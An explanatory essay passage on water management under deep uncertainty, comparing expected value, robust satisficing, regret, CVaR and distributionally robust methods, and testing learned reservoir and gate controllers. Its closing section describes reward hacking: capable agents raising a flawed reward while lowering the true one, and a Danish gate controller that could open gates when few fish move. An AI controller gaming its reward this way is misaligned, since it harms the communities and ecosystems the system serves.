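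The Colorado's history is therefore strong evidence against treating the past century as a fair sample of the next few decades, but weaker evidence against using probabilities at all. An analyst who gave some weight to the council's conclusion would have assigned a higher probability to a dry decade, although in 2007 there was no agreed way to choose that weight.

### How later projections did

In 2016 the agency was still resampling the full record, extended to 2012, for its longer projections. By 2021 it was using a "stress test" that resampled only 1988 to 2019. Flow averaged 14.7 million acre-feet a year from 1906 to 2019 but 13.3 million in the stress-test years, so the choice of period alone changed the assumed supply by nearly a tenth. Prairie warned that a risk measured this way is "completely dependent on the composition of the chosen ensemble" (the set of flow sequences).

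Shorter forecasts have made large errors too. The agency's 24-Month Study projects reservoir levels up to two years ahead and includes a "most probable" forecast. Kuhn and Schmidt (2025), in *Awaiting the Colorado River 24-Month Study*, compared one of these forecasts, from the summer of 2024, with the outcome. The forecast was that Lake Powell would hold 10.36 million acre-feet at the end of July 2025. The lake actually held 7.46 million and was 38 feet lower than forecast. One error proves little, but Kuhn had argued four years earlier that the study's assumptions didn't fully reflect how climate change was drying the basin. These errors can directly affect water users. Circle of Blue's *Colorado River Forecasts Not a Crystal Ball* explains that the 2021 shortage declaration depended on the most probable forecast for Lake Mead.

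*Historical Water Supply Outlooks*, from the University of Arizona climate research programme CLIMAS, describes a wider check of seasonal streamflow forecasts. On most streams the forecasts were too close to average, which made them too high in dry years and too low in wet ones. Forecasts of unusually low or high flows were generally right, but such flows happened far more often than forecasters predicted. Forecasts made in May were better than those made in January. An optimiser that relied on the early forecasts would tend to prepare too little for extremes.

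In its *5-Year Probabilistic Projections*, the Bureau of Reclamation still reports the chance that each reservoir will become critically low. For the rules after 2026, though, Zeff and colleagues (some of whom work at the Bureau) combined stress-test flows, two sets of climate-model projections, a severe drought from 1576 to 1600, and historical flows adjusted for warming, without assigning any of them a likelihood in advance.

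### Combining rival models

Defenders of expected value can accept all this and still want explicit probabilities. The philosopher John Broome, whom Mogensen and Thorstad quote, accepts that the evidence on climate change doesn't determine a single set of odds but advises policymakers to "do your best with probabilities and values". James Doss-Gollin and Klaus Keller propose a way to do this in *A Subjective Bayesian Framework for Synthesizing Deep Uncertainties in Climate Risk Management* (2023). Analysts explore many scenarios and models, as in robust decision making, and then give them explicit subjective weights to produce one combined distribution.

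In the district's case, three climate models might put the chance of a severe drought at 2, 12 and 40 per cent. With weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, the combined chance is 14.6 per cent and full delivery is the better rule. If the analysts move 0.1 of the weight from the first model to the third, the chance rises to 18.4 per cent and hedging is better. The officials now know that they disagree about how much to believe the driest model. If the combined odds are right, this disagreement matters little, because the rules differ by less than $2 million a year in both cases.

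Critics of the combined figure would point out that if the driest model is right, full delivery loses an average of $13.7 million a year compared with hedging. The combined figure includes this possibility, but the officials can't tell from 14.6 per cent alone that it came from three models that disagree by a factor of 20. The officials may reasonably want to treat it differently from a 14.6 per cent chance based on a thousand past storms.

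### Choosing with a set of probabilities

Daniel Ellsberg showed in 1961 that many people do make such a distinction. In one example, an urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Most people would rather bet on red than on black. But if yellow also wins in both bets, most would rather have black or yellow, which covers exactly 60 balls, than red or yellow. No single set of probabilities fits both choices, because the first implies that black is less likely than red and the second implies that it is more likely. Under Savage's sure-thing principle, yellow shouldn't affect either choice, because it pays the same in both of the bets being compared. Ellsberg called the kind of uncertainty people were avoiding "ambiguity".

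Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave a formal theory of such choices in 1989. They replaced one of the standard axioms with weaker conditions, including a preference for spreading bets when the odds are ambiguous. Anyone who meets their axioms acts as if they hold a set of probability distributions, P, and rank each option a by its lowest expected utility:

V(a) = min over p in P of { p₁u(a, s₁) + … + pₙu(a, sₙ) }

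If the district considers any chance of severe drought from 5 to 30 per cent plausible, the lowest expected benefit is $65.3 million for full delivery, $72.9 million for hedging and $58.5 million for austerity, so the district hedges. If the range is 5 to 15 per cent, full delivery has the highest minimum, at $79.3 million compared with $77.9 million for hedging. The choice between full delivery and hedging depends on whether the top of the range is above 17.4 per cent. This method is useful when people can agree on a range but not on a number, but its result depends only on the most pessimistic distribution in the set.

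Other rules use the same set differently. A permissive rule allows any option that is best under at least one distribution in the set. With the range of 5 to 30 per cent, it would rule out austerity but leave the district to choose between the other two options. A strict rule allows only an option that is best under every distribution, and here no option qualifies. An autonomous system with either rule would need a further instruction before it could act.

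### Robust satisficing as a norm

Mogensen and Thorstad examine whether people facing deep uncertainty ought to practice robust satisficing, which means choosing the option that gives satisfactory results across the widest range of possibilities. They first consider justifying this norm by its track record, but find too little evidence because the methods are recent and the policies will take decades to play out. Past failures of conventional forecasting do little to strengthen the case, because they would support many alternatives equally well.

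They are more sympathetic to the argument that it is unwise to pick a policy that is best under one guess at the probabilities but could be disastrous under others the evidence allows. They extend this objection to Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule, which ignores all the moderate distributions. A policy should get some credit for doing well under most of the plausible distributions.

But saying "most" requires a way to count or weigh probability distributions. If those weights are themselves probabilities, averaging over them produces a single distribution, and the decision-maker is back to using ordinary expected value. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest this might be avoided because the evidence itself may be imprecise, so that no distribution in the set is the correct one and the weights can't be the chances that each is correct. Mogensen and Thorstad aren't sure readers will find this convincing,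 partly because writers on robust decision making often call the probabilities "unknown", which suggests that there is a correct distribution to find.

That answer to the charge of hidden probabilities doesn't work for counts of futures, such as the scores from the 1,200 futures in the Colorado draft, because only one future will occur. Mogensen and Thorstad find the charge harder to avoid in such cases. Prairie's presentation makes it harder still, since he lists "wide range of futures, all equally likely" among the basic concepts of the approach. The Bureau of Reclamation later took the more careful position that the scores only rank alternatives.

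Mogensen and Thorstad then ask why a robust policy should be satisfactory under many distributions rather than the best under many. They treat each distribution as a voter. If 60 of 100 favour hedging and 40 favour full delivery, hedging wins. But if the district splits hedging into two slightly different versions that get 30 votes each, full delivery wins with 40. Satisficing works like approval voting, where each voter supports every option that is good enough. A voter who accepts one version of hedging will usually accept the other, so adding a near-copy doesn't change the result. They consider this a strong reason to prefer satisficing to counting how often each option comes first.

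The same reasoning leads Mogensen and Thorstad to reject Lempert and colleagues' use of regret as the test of what is good enough. Under the earlier test, which accepted a regret of up to $10 million, full delivery and hedging each passed in two futures. If someone proposes a poor rule worth $20 million in the first two futures and $65 million in a severe drought, the regret from hedging in that drought rises from $5 million to $15 million. Hedging then passes in only one future, so adding a rule that nobody wants has made full delivery win. A fixed standard of $50 million avoids this. Mogensen and Thorstad add that a catastrophe nothing could have prevented involves zero regret but is still a catastrophe.

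Their case for a fixed standard is convincing, especially for software that may generate thousands of near-identical policies. They don't claim to have shown that robust satisficing is the best norm. Other voting methods also avoid the weaknesses of counting first choices, and some don't need a standard for what is good enough. They consider this the most serious obstacle to justifying the satisficing part of the norm.

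### What forecasting record would settle the dispute

Forecasts are well calibrated if events given a 10 per cent chance happen about 10 per cent of the time. The district's decision only needs forecasts that reliably distinguish chances below 17 per cent from chances above it. Telling a 10 per cent chance from a 25 per cent chance with reasonable confidence would take about 50 independent forecasts, over which one would expect about 5 severe droughts at 10 per cent and 12 or 13 at 25 per cent. On a single river, with one forecast for each decade, collecting that many would take 500 years.

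Researchers could collect the evidence faster by pooling data from many rivers, but neighbouring rivers tend to have droughts at the same time, so 50 rivers in one region may provide only a few independent cases. They could also hide the later part of each record and test which methods would have predicted it. This is worth doing, though people who already know what happened may choose methods that fit it.

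Evidence for relying on expected value would include calibrated ten-year forecasts, published in advance, from many climates and for rivers that had changed as well as stable ones. The policies chosen with those forecasts would also have to deliver roughly the benefits their designers promised, or the optimizer's curse would still be a problem. Evidence for robust design would show what happened on the Colorado repeated elsewhere, with flows falling outside the forecasters' 90 per cent ranges much more often than one time in ten. If the forecast ranges were wide but well calibrated, a combined distribution like Doss-Gollin and Keller's could still be good enough to choose a rule.

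## What robustness costs and how it is measured

The water district can think of hedging as insurance. At the original odds of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, hedging brings in $4.5 million a year less on average than full delivery, a loss of about 5 per cent. Operations researchers call this average loss the price of robustness.

Compared with full delivery, the hedged rule loses $15 million if flows stay as recorded, but gains $5 million if they are drier and $50 million if they are severely dry. Weighted by probability, the district gives up $10.5 million a year and gets back $6 million, or 57 cents per dollar. Under the austere rule, it would give up $30 million and get back $5.5 million, or 18 cents per dollar. Moving from the hedged rule to the austere one costs another $20 million a year on average and adds only $5 million in a severe drought. A district could reasonably accept the hedged rule as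 cheap insurance but reject the austere rule as wasteful.

The expected loss from hedging depends on the probability of a severe drought, and disappears once that probability passes the break-even point of about 17 per cent. If the district's probabilities are doubtful, so is its estimate of this loss. One way to address this is to design policies under one set of probabilities and test them under another.

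### Averaging the worst outcomes

Such tests need a measure of how bad the bad years are. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average result in the worst cases, such as the worst 10 per cent. At the 90 per cent level, analysts sort the simulated years by cost and average the most expensive tenth. A simpler measure, value at risk, gives only the cost at which that tenth begins, so it stays the same even if the worst year becomes twice as expensive.

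The table applies the idea to the district's three rules, with the original probabilities and benefits in millions of dollars.

| Release rule | Average of worst 10% | Worst 20% | Worst 50% | All cases |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Full delivery | 0 | 35 | 68 | 84 |
| Hedged | 50 | 62.5 | 74 | 79.5 |
| Austere | 55 | 57.5 | 59 | 59.5 |

A district that considers less than about the worst 13 per cent of cases will choose the austere rule. If it considers more than the worst 70 per cent, it will choose full delivery, and in between it will hedge. The probabilities are the same throughout, so the choice changes only with the share of worst cases the district considers.

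### A hydropower reservoir with the wrong forecast

Affognon, Ndiaye and colleagues (2026), in *InFlow*, measured the price of robustness for a simulated hydropower reservoir. They used distributionally robust optimisation, which looks for the policy that does best when the true probabilities are less favourable than the model's. One version applies Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule to every distribution within a fixed distance of the model's. InFlow uses a softer version. It imagines an opponent who can choose any probabilities but pays a larger penalty the further they are from the model's. If the possible future costs are v₁ to vₙ, with model probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the program plans for a cost of

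max over q of { q₁v₁ + … + qₙvₙ − D(q, p)/γ } = (1/γ) ln[ p₁exp(γv₁) + … + pₙexp(γvₙ) ]

Here q is the opponent's set of probabilities, and D(q, p) is the relative entropy, the sum of qᵢ ln(qᵢ/pᵢ) over all i, which is zero when q and p match. The number γ represents distrust of the model. When γ is close to zero, the penalty is so heavy that the program uses the ordinary average.

The opponent's best reply multiplies each probability by exp(γv) and rescales the results so they add to 1. Suppose a dry spell would cause a loss v of 0.4, any other outcome would cause no loss, and the model gives the dry spell a 10 per cent chance. The program then plans as if the chance were 20 per cent with γ at 2, or 45 per cent with γ at 5. The reweighting raises the probabilities only of outcomes with large losses.

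The simulated reservoir holds about five months of average inflow, and demand for electricity is highest when the river is low. Thermal power stations make up any shortfall, at a cost that rises with the size of the shortfall. Affognon and colleagues prepared three policies, with γ at 0, 2 and 5, and ran each through the same 3,000 four-year inflow sequences. They dropped the first year of each sequence, which left 9,000 years to score for each policy. They then repeated the test with average dry-season inflow 40 per cent lower than the policies assumed.

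Costs in the table are in the study's own units, and the percentages compare each policy with γ = 0 in the same world.

| World | Policy | Mean yearly cost | Mean of worst tenth (CVaR) | Worst year |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nominal | γ = 0 | 0.0749 | 0.319 | 0.690 |
| Nominal | γ = 2 | 0.0751 (+0.2%) | 0.306 (−4.2%) | 0.674 |
| Nominal | γ = 5 | 0.0783 (+4.6%) | 0.284 (−11.2%) | 0.643 |
| Stressed | γ = 0 | 0.1045 | 0.391 | 0.736 |
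| Stressed | γ = 2 | 0.1032 (−1.2%) | 0.375 (−4.0%) | 0.716 |
| Stressed | γ = 5 | 0.1041 (−0.4%) | 0.346 (−11.5%) | 0.691 |

When the model was right, the most cautious policy cost 4.6 per cent more on average (95 per cent interval 4.1 to 5.1) but reduced costs in the worst tenth of years by 11.2 per cent. When the model was too optimistic, the policy still reduced costs in the worst years, and its average cost was 0.4 per cent lower, a difference too small to distinguish from zero.

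As with the district's rules, the first increase in caution gave the most protection relative to the added cost. Setting γ at 2 reduced the cost of the worst years by 4.2 per cent and raised the average cost by only 0.2 per cent. Raising γ to 5 reduced the cost of the worst years by another 7 percentage points but raised the average cost by another 4.4 points.

The 4.6 per cent figure also understates the added cost to users in ordinary years, because the average includes the savings in bad ones. Outside each policy's worst tenth of years, the mean cost rises from about 0.048 to 0.056, or 16 per cent. With γ at 2, it rises by about 3 per cent. A utility that tells customers robustness costs 5 per cent should expect complaints, because they will pay more than that in nine years out of ten.

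The cautious policies hold back water early. They raise the value of stored water most in the weeks when there is still time to fill the reservoir, and proportionally least during the drought. In a separate test, Affognon and colleagues made the program set each week's release before it received that week's inflow figure, which raised average costs by 5.8 per cent in the nominal world. Having the figure in time therefore saved slightly more than the strongest of the three policies added to average costs.

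The reservoir is hypothetical, and Affognon and colleagues warn against assuming these percentages apply to hydropower in general. They also tested an error in only one direction. If the river had been wetter than expected, the cautious policies would probably have added some cost and given little protection. The results don't identify a natural value for γ either, because the planned cost rose smoothly as γ increased from 0 to 10 in twelve settings. Affognon and colleagues suggest deriving γ from how much the inflow statistics vary between samples of the record, or from the reliability an operator requires.

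Some of the burden of caution can fall on people outside the system. On the Hii River in Japan, a channel opened in 2013 diverts severe floods into the neighbouring Kando River to protect towns that lie below the riverbed. Yoshioka, Tsujimura and colleagues (2026) simulated 1,000 years of the channel's operation in *Distributionally robust decision-making under ambiguity*. When they gave flood risk on the Hii sixteen times as much weight, the largest flow diverted each year averaged 652 cubic metres a second, up from 383. They don't estimate what this would cost, but the channel would have to be big enough for the extra water, and diverting more of the river would carry more sediment into the Kando.

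### Three forecast policies at Lake Oroville

Making a policy robust to forecast errors may sacrifice less performance than making it robust to a changing climate. Taylor and three co-authors tested this at Lake Oroville, the largest reservoir in California's State Water Project. They measured each policy by its required flood pool, the empty space the reservoir must keep to get through a flood safely. A smaller flood pool leaves more room to store water.

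They compared three ways of using forecasts:

- A risk curve limits the chance of overfilling the reservoir, as in their study of 14 reservoirs.
- Model predictive control plans the releases again every day over the whole forecast period, with penalties for coming close to a spill and for drawing the lake too low.
- A simple inflow rule uses only the total inflow forecast for the next one to five days, taken at the 70th percentile of the forecast versions.

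Oroville has had few great floods, and each has only one set of real forecasts. CW3E's *Comparing the Robustness of Forecast-Informed Reservoir Operating Policies under Forecast Uncertainty* (2026) therefore enlarges the floods of 1986, 1997, 2006 and 2017 to sizes expected once in 100, 200 and 300 years, and adds 100 artificial sets of forecasts with errors like those of the real ones. In these tests, model predictive control did well in the enlarged floods with the original forecasts, but the flood pool it needed varied much more across the artificial forecasts than it did under the other policies. The simple inflow rule was less sensitive to forecast errors but needed more empty space.

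Taylor's team found that the version of the risk curve fitted to artificial forecasts, rather than the original ones, was the most robust to forecast error. Leaving the largest historical flood out of the fitting did not make the risk curve worse, as long as they gave little weight to avoiding drawdown. The curve also needed a smaller flood pool than the simple rule. Model predictive control made very good use of accurate forecasts, but judging it on the original forecasts alone would have overstated its reliability.

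The policies lost little stored water. From 1990 to 2019, every policy's drawdowns were smaller than the river's later inflow in the same water year, so the lake could have refilled even after a false alarm. CW3E cautions that reservoirs with less reliable late-season inflow may be more sensitive to such drawdowns.

The designers also had to choose how much weight to give drawdown relative to flood risk. CW3E notes that in many cases this weight affected the required flood pool more than the type of policy did.

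### How the measure decides the winner

The district's payoff table gives different answers to different questions, even when everyone accepts its figures.

| What the district asks for | Rule it should choose | Deciding figures |
|---|---|---|
| Highest expected value (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) | Full delivery | $84 million, against 79.5 and 59.5 |
| Best result in the worst future | Austere | $55 million, against 50 and 0 |
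| Smallest greatest regret | Hedged | $15 million, against 40 and 55 |
| At least $50 million in as many futures as possible | Hedged or austere | Both pass in three |
| At least $65 million in as many futures as possible | Full delivery or hedged | Both pass in two |

Worst-case choice, also called maximin, needs no probabilities, but it considers only each rule's worst result. The district would choose the austere rule for an extra $5 million in a severe drought, even if the hedged rule were worth a billion dollars in every other future. The satisficing standard matters just as much. If it rises from $50 million to $65 million, the austere rule goes from passing in all three futures to passing in none, even though its benefits are unchanged.

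A compromise proposed by the economist Leonid Hurwicz takes a weighted average of each rule's best and worst results. The more pessimistic the district is, the more weight it gives the worst result. Full delivery has the best average if that weight is less than about 23 per cent, and the austere rule has the best average if it is more than 83 per cent. Hedging is best across the wide range in between, which is a better argument for it than its score on any one measure.

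*Robustness Metrics*, by McPhail, Maier and colleagues, explains these disagreements between robustness measures by breaking each measure into three steps. Analysts first decide whether to use a policy's results as they are, convert them to regret, or mark them as pass or fail. They then choose which futures to count, such as only the worst one or all of them. Finally, they combine the results, for example by taking the average or the spread. Measures based on the same choices at these steps tend to rank policies alike.

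McPhail and colleagues applied ten robustness measures to existing sets of plans to see how often the measures disagree. They compared 72 water supply plans for southern Adelaide in 125 futures, 19 release policies for Lake Como in Italy in 28 futures, and 11 flood protection plans for an imaginary Dutch river in 3,000 futures. The table shows the share of pairs of plans that two measures ranked in the same order.

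| Measures compared | Adelaide, supply | Como, flooding | Como, irrigation | Dutch river, flood damage |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Worst case and greatest regret | 46% | 98% | 90% | 98% |
| Plain average and greatest regret | 95% | 95% | 94% | 100% |
| Worst case and best case | 49% | 49% | 68% | 95% |

Much of the apparent conflict behind the 46 per cent for Adelaide comes from ties. Many of the plans had a reliability of zero in the worst future, meaning that supply fell short of demand in every year, so worst-case choice could not separate them. This is a practical weakness of the measure, because it cannot help analysts choose a plan if they include a future so dry that every plan fails completely.

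Most of the other figures in the first two rows are high because the better plans were better in most futures. If one plan does at least as well as another in every future, the worst case, the average and the greatest regret can't rank them in opposite orders. Each of the district's three rules is best in a different future, so the measures may rank them differently. Before debating which measure to use, planners should check whether their leading plans also do best in different futures.

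Measures of consistency caused much more disagreement. One measures how results cluster around the middle, regardless of how good they are, and it matched the plain average on only 9 per cent of pairs in Adelaide. Another, which adds up how far a policy's worse results fall below its own median, has a similar problem. A release rule worth $20 million in every future would get a perfect score on it and beat all three of the district's rules.

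That danger grows when a program searches for the policy with the best robustness score instead of comparing a few that people have proposed. In *Solving the robustness puzzle*, Huang, Sangiorgio and colleagues tried such a search with six robustness measures, on a hypothetical dam in northern Australia and on Lake Como. A small neural network set the releases at the dam, and a related type of network set them at the lake. For comparison, they also optimised policies for one future at a time and then tested how robust those policies were.

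At the dam, the two approaches were almost equally robust across the similar futures of the 2030s, but the direct search was much better at keeping the reservoir above its critical level in the more varied futures of the 2080s, whichever measure it used. At Lake Como, it improved protection against floods and very low water but made shortages for farms and power plants downstream noticeably worse. Huang and colleagues warn that a few extreme futures can have a disproportionate effect on such a search. It may greatly reduce performance elsewhere for a small gain in a future that someone included with little thought.

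### Who should choose

McPhail and colleagues suggest how to match the measure to the decision. Pass-or-fail standards suit a firm requirement, such as a city's need for enough water. Regret measures suit people who worry about paying for infrastructure they turn out not to need. Extreme futures deserve more attention when the consequences of failure are worse. They also summarise an earlier study of Lake Como, which found that analysts could underestimate how well the system would perform if their measure didn't match the decision-maker's preferences.

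This guidance helps once someone has decided what matters, but the people who share a river may disagree about that. Suppose the $15 million that hedging costs in ordinary conditions falls entirely on farmers, while city households get all the extra water in dry ones. The farmers would prefer to judge the rules by their average result, and the households by their worst. Neither group is mistaken, and the district cannot determine which to favour by doing more modelling. If the software's designers choose the measure, they settle the dispute without having to answer to either group.

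Engineers should still set some standards, such as the lowest lake level at which a dam's outlets work safely. But if $50 million keeps household taps running and $65 million also keeps some farms in business, the district's board should choose between the two amounts, because the users can hold the board to account.

The board also needs to see which policies each measure would lead to before it commits. Bonham built an interactive tool for this, with more than 50 robustness measures and 463 possible policies for Lake Mead. In a trial analysis, measures chosen in advance led to policies that did poorly on the worst shortages, and the user found this out only by exploring the trade-offs. The tool let the user change the measures and narrow the list to seven policies.

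People who choose a measure after seeing the results can pick the one that favours the plan they already wanted. Choosing in advance prevents this but may lock in a measure whose effects nobody understood, as in Bonham's example. A sensible compromise is to agree on basic needs first, allow revisions afterwards, and publish each revision with the reason for it and the rule that would otherwise have been chosen.

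For an autonomous policy system, the board should do this before the software takes over. The board, not the contractor who maintains the code, should also keep the power to change the measure later.

If the farms and the city still can't agree, they can bargain over the cost. The city could pay the farms $15 million in each year that flows are as recorded. At the original odds, it would pay an average of $10.5 million a year for water worth $6 million. The city would then find out whether its residents want protection from a severe drought enough to pay the extra $4.5 million a year.

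## Whether learned controllers hold up in unfamiliar conditions

A learned controller is a policy that a computer finds by machine learning, usually through trial and error in a simulator. Its designers decide what to reward and which futures to train on, but they don't write the policy. They may not know how it will respond to a lake level or a run of dry years that never occurred in training.

### What is in use in 2026

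Much water equipment already acts without a person's approval. For example, a pump may start when the water in a tank falls below one level and stop when it rises above another. Such a pump is a small autonomous system, but engineers write its rules by hand and anyone can read them.

Learned systems have mostly given advice so far. The prototype for Amman's pipes only monitors them and makes recommendations. At Lake Mendocino, managers use forecasts but still decide for themselves whether to keep the extra water.

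Under supervised control, the last stage of the plan for Amman, the software acts while a person watches and can overrule it. Autonomous control by a learned policy is even rarer. *Combined Particle Swarm Optimization and Reinforcement Learning for Water Level Control* may describe one case. It reports a real deployment of its water-level controller as well as simulations, but it presents the method as a foundation for autonomous water management.

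Utilities are also considering language models. In Water Online's *AI Is Already Entering The Water Sector* (September 2026), six specialists describe increasingly serious warnings about connecting AI agents to critical infrastructure, but they think a more practical question for most utilities is what to do with generative AI today. Almost all the evidence on how learned controllers cope with unfamiliar conditions therefore comes from simulations.

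### Two ways to learn a release rule

Direct policy search starts with a rule whose form is fixed but whose numbers are not yet set. The water district might use "deliver full demand above storage level A, and cut deliveries by B per cent below it". A program tries many values of A and B, simulates each pair, combines the best ones and discards the worst. *Multiobjective Direct Policy Search Using Physically Based Operating Rules in Multireservoir Systems* (2020) describes this cycle.

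In Cohen, Zeff and Herman (2021), in *How do the properties of training scenarios influence the robustness*, the search looks for

θ* = the θ that maximises [J(θ, s₁) + … + J(θ, sₙ)] / n

Here θ is the list of adjustable numbers, and J(θ, s) is the score of the resulting policy in training future s. The average weights every training future equally, so choosing the mix of futures has the same effect as choosing their probabilities. Cohen and colleagues tuned 34 numbers for three large reservoirs in northern California, including those that control how cautiously to read snowpack forecasts and how far to cut releases. They kept the form of the existing rules so that operators could interpret the result. Other researchers use a neural network, which can represent more complicated rules but is harder to interpret.

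When there are several objectives, J is a list of scores. The search then returns a set of policies in which no policy beats another on every objective, and people choose among them. *Reinforcement Learning of Multi Timescale Forecast Information for Designing Operating Policies* (2025) extended the search at Lake Como so that it also learned which information to take from short-term and seasonal forecasts.

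Reinforcement learning usually works on one decision at a time. The program observes the state of the reservoir, chooses a release, receives a reward and sees the next state. One common method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s. After each step it makes the correction

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

where r is the reward, s′ is the next state, γ discounts later rewards and α sets the size of the correction. If the program values a release at 20, but the release brings 10 now and leads to a state worth 14, the estimate moves part of the way from 20 to 24. This is the Bellman equation again, with experience in place of known probabilities.

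A learned controller has to get its experience from a simulator, because one that learned on a real dam would make its early mistakes there, with real floods and shortages.

### The Gym4ReaL dam

Salaorni, De Paola and colleagues (2025), in *Gym4ReaL*, offer a set of simulated tasks for comparing reinforcement learning programs. One is a dam with the dimensions and flow records of Lake Como. Each day the controller sees the lake level, a moving average of past demand and the time of year, and asks for a release. The simulator reduces or increases the request if the dam couldn't physically carry it out or if it breaks the rules on minimum flow. Apart from adjustable weights, the day's reward is

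−max(d − max(u − m, 0), 0) − F − L − λ₁(a − u)² − λ₂ max(u − d, 0)

d is the demand, u is the actual release, m is the minimum flow and a is the release the controller asked for. The first term penalises any shortfall that remains after the minimum flow is set aside. F is 1 on days when the lake is above its flood threshold, and L is 1 on days when it is below its low-water threshold. The last two terms discourage impossible requests and releases beyond demand.

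If demand is 100 cubic metres a second, the minimum flow is 5 and the release is 80, the shortfall is 25. With every weight set to 1, the controller's penalty for that shortfall is the same as for 25 days of flooding. The weights, which a person has to choose, therefore strongly affect how the controller treats floods.

Salaorni and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a popular method that changes the policy only slightly at each update. They trained it on the first 52 years of a record from 1946 to 2010 and tested it on the last 13. PPO earned a higher average reward than four simple rules: release a random amount, always release the middle or the maximum of the permitted range, or follow a moving average of past demand. It also varied little from year to year and prevented overflows much more effectively than the rules did.

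None of those rules uses the lake level, so beating them is a weak test of a controller that does. The standard operating policy would have been a stronger baseline, as would the human operators' past releases, which can be worked out from the same data. The result also comes from a single training run, tested on the same lake in the years immediately after the training period. Salaorni and colleagues caution that success on their tasks doesn't guarantee success in real use.

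Reinforcement learning did worse when compared with a stronger method. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Water Management* (Osika, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2025) simulated monthly releases from four dams on the Nile over 20 years, with separate goals for irrigation in Egypt and Sudan, the water level behind Egypt's High Aswan Dam, and hydropower in Ethiopia. It compared three reinforcement learning methods with a direct policy search designed for reservoirs. The main measure was hypervolume, which reflects how wide a range of good compromises a method finds. The best reinforcement learning method reached 68 per cent of the direct search's score, and the other two reached 10 and 1 per cent.

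The direct search also had more practice, with 4.8 million decisions (20,000 trials of 240 monthly decisions each) compared with the learners' 200,000. Osika and colleagues chose these amounts because each method appeared to have converged, so extra practice might not have closed the gap. But the comparison measures how well the methods find policies for a known river, and gives little evidence of how those policies would do on a changed one.

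### Tests outside the training conditions

A stronger test changes the conditions on purpose. *Safe and Near-Optimal Gate Control* (Kristjansen, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) does this for Ringkøbing Fjord on Denmark's west coast, where 14 gates separate the fjord from the North Sea. Human operators work the gates today and try to keep the fjord's water level between 0 and 25 centimetres above a reference level while letting fish and boats through.

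The learned controller trains in a simulator that uses the latest three-day forecast of sea level and wind. It learns a new strategy each time a new forecast arrives, as often as every six hours. Kristjansen and colleagues tested the controllers with normal, high and low seas. Only the learned controllers met the safety requirements, and they performed about as well as the baseline controller on the other goals. Frequent relearning lets the controller respond to a rising sea without anyone rewriting its rule, as long as the simulator still describes the fjord correctly.

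Cohen and colleagues studied which climate projections best prepare a policy for futures it was not trained on. For each of 97 projections for 2070 to 2100, they calculated the regret of the existing operating rules, meaning how far those rules fell short of what the search could achieve with exact knowledge of that future. They then trained policies on different groups of projections and tested them on others.

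Policies trained on 13 high-regret futures did better in mild wet futures than policies trained on 37 mild futures, some wet and some dry. Training on the high-regret futures produced policies that held water back within the year, which helped in drier futures too. Even a large training set apparently does little to improve a controller if it is full of easy years.

Cohen and colleagues kept only those policies that beat the existing rules in every test future, so the results leave out policies that failed. A water agency couldn't use this filter, because it would have to know how each policy performs in futures that haven't happened yet. The climate projections also share models and assumptions, so there were fewer independent tests than test futures.

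In more recent work, the controller retrains itself. Sunkara, Herman and colleagues simulated a system for Lake Oroville that learns a release rule and thresholds for when to relearn it. The system did at least as well as the historical benchmark and still performed well in climate projections it hadn't trained on. The decision to relearn depended mainly on demand, flood costs and average annual flow.

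Testers can also go beyond the record by enlarging past floods, as in the study of three forecast policies at Oroville. CW3E notes that for floods smaller than the 300-year event, nearly all the forecast policies needed much less empty space than the dam reserves now. But an enlarged flood keeps the shape of the old one, so these tests don't show what happens when two large storms arrive in an order that the record doesn't contain. In the study of 14 Californian reservoirs, a cluster of floods in 2017 caused nearly all the unsafe releases.

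Some controllers have built-in assumptions about the seasons that climate change could undermine. *DRL-Based Medium-Term Planning of Renewable-Integrated Self-Scheduling Cascaded Hydropower* (2025) trains a hydropower planner to keep its reservoirs within the range that human operators prefer at each time of year. If storage leaves that range, the simulated year ends and the planner receives no further reward. This passes on the operators' experience efficiently, but if the wet season moved by a month, the planner would have learned to avoid storage levels that were now needed.

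*A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends that testers state which parts of a system they changed and by how much, and claim robustness only to those changes. By that standard, the Danish controllers passed a test of different sea levels, which does not show whether they are robust to heavy rain inland.

### A changed river and a wrong reward

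Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a system trained on and those it meets in use. A controller trained in the Danish simulator is clearly exposed to it, because the simulator assumes that streams always bring in the average flow for the month, which in January is about 5,160 cubic metres a minute. If a high sea kept the gates shut for three days, that flow would raise the fjord by about 8 centimetres. If extreme rain tripled the flow, the fjord would rise by 23 centimetres over the same three days, almost the whole safe range.

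The controller would detect the higher water each time it relearned its strategy, but it would keep predicting that the rise would slow down. It might therefore miss a low tide when it could have let water out. Kristjansen and colleagues say their average doesn't cover extreme rainfall or deep snowmelt.

A simulator simplified for training can create a similar gap. Some learning methods need a smooth model, so programmers replace on-off switches with gradual changes. *Model-Driven Policy Optimization in Differentiable Simulators via Stochastic Exploration* (Aroosh and Taitler, 2026) shows, using a power generation task, that heavy smoothing makes the policies that look best in the simulator differ from those that work under the true dynamics.

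Objective misspecification is a different failure, in which the reward leaves out something people value. It can happen even when the simulator is perfect. In the Gym4ReaL dam, for instance, the penalty for a day above the flood threshold is the same whether the water is a centimetre or a metre too high. Suppose one release plan would leave the lake 5 centimetres over the threshold for three days and another would leave it a metre over for one day. The deeper flood would score better, with a penalty of 1 instead of 3. Raising the weight on floods would only widen that gap.

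A weak search might never find a plan that exploits a flaw in the reward, but a strong one is more likely to. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested this in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, using simulated tasks that included traffic control and pandemic policy. More capable agents often scored higher on the flawed reward but lower on the true one. In some cases the true score dropped sharply once the agents passed a certain level of capability.

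The reward can also be wrong because people measure what is convenient. Nobody counts the fish that pass through the Danish gates, so the authority uses the time the gates are open as a proxy. A controller could earn the full reward by opening a gate when few fish are moving. The reward also doesn't account directly for the fjord's salinity, because measurements arrive only once a week.

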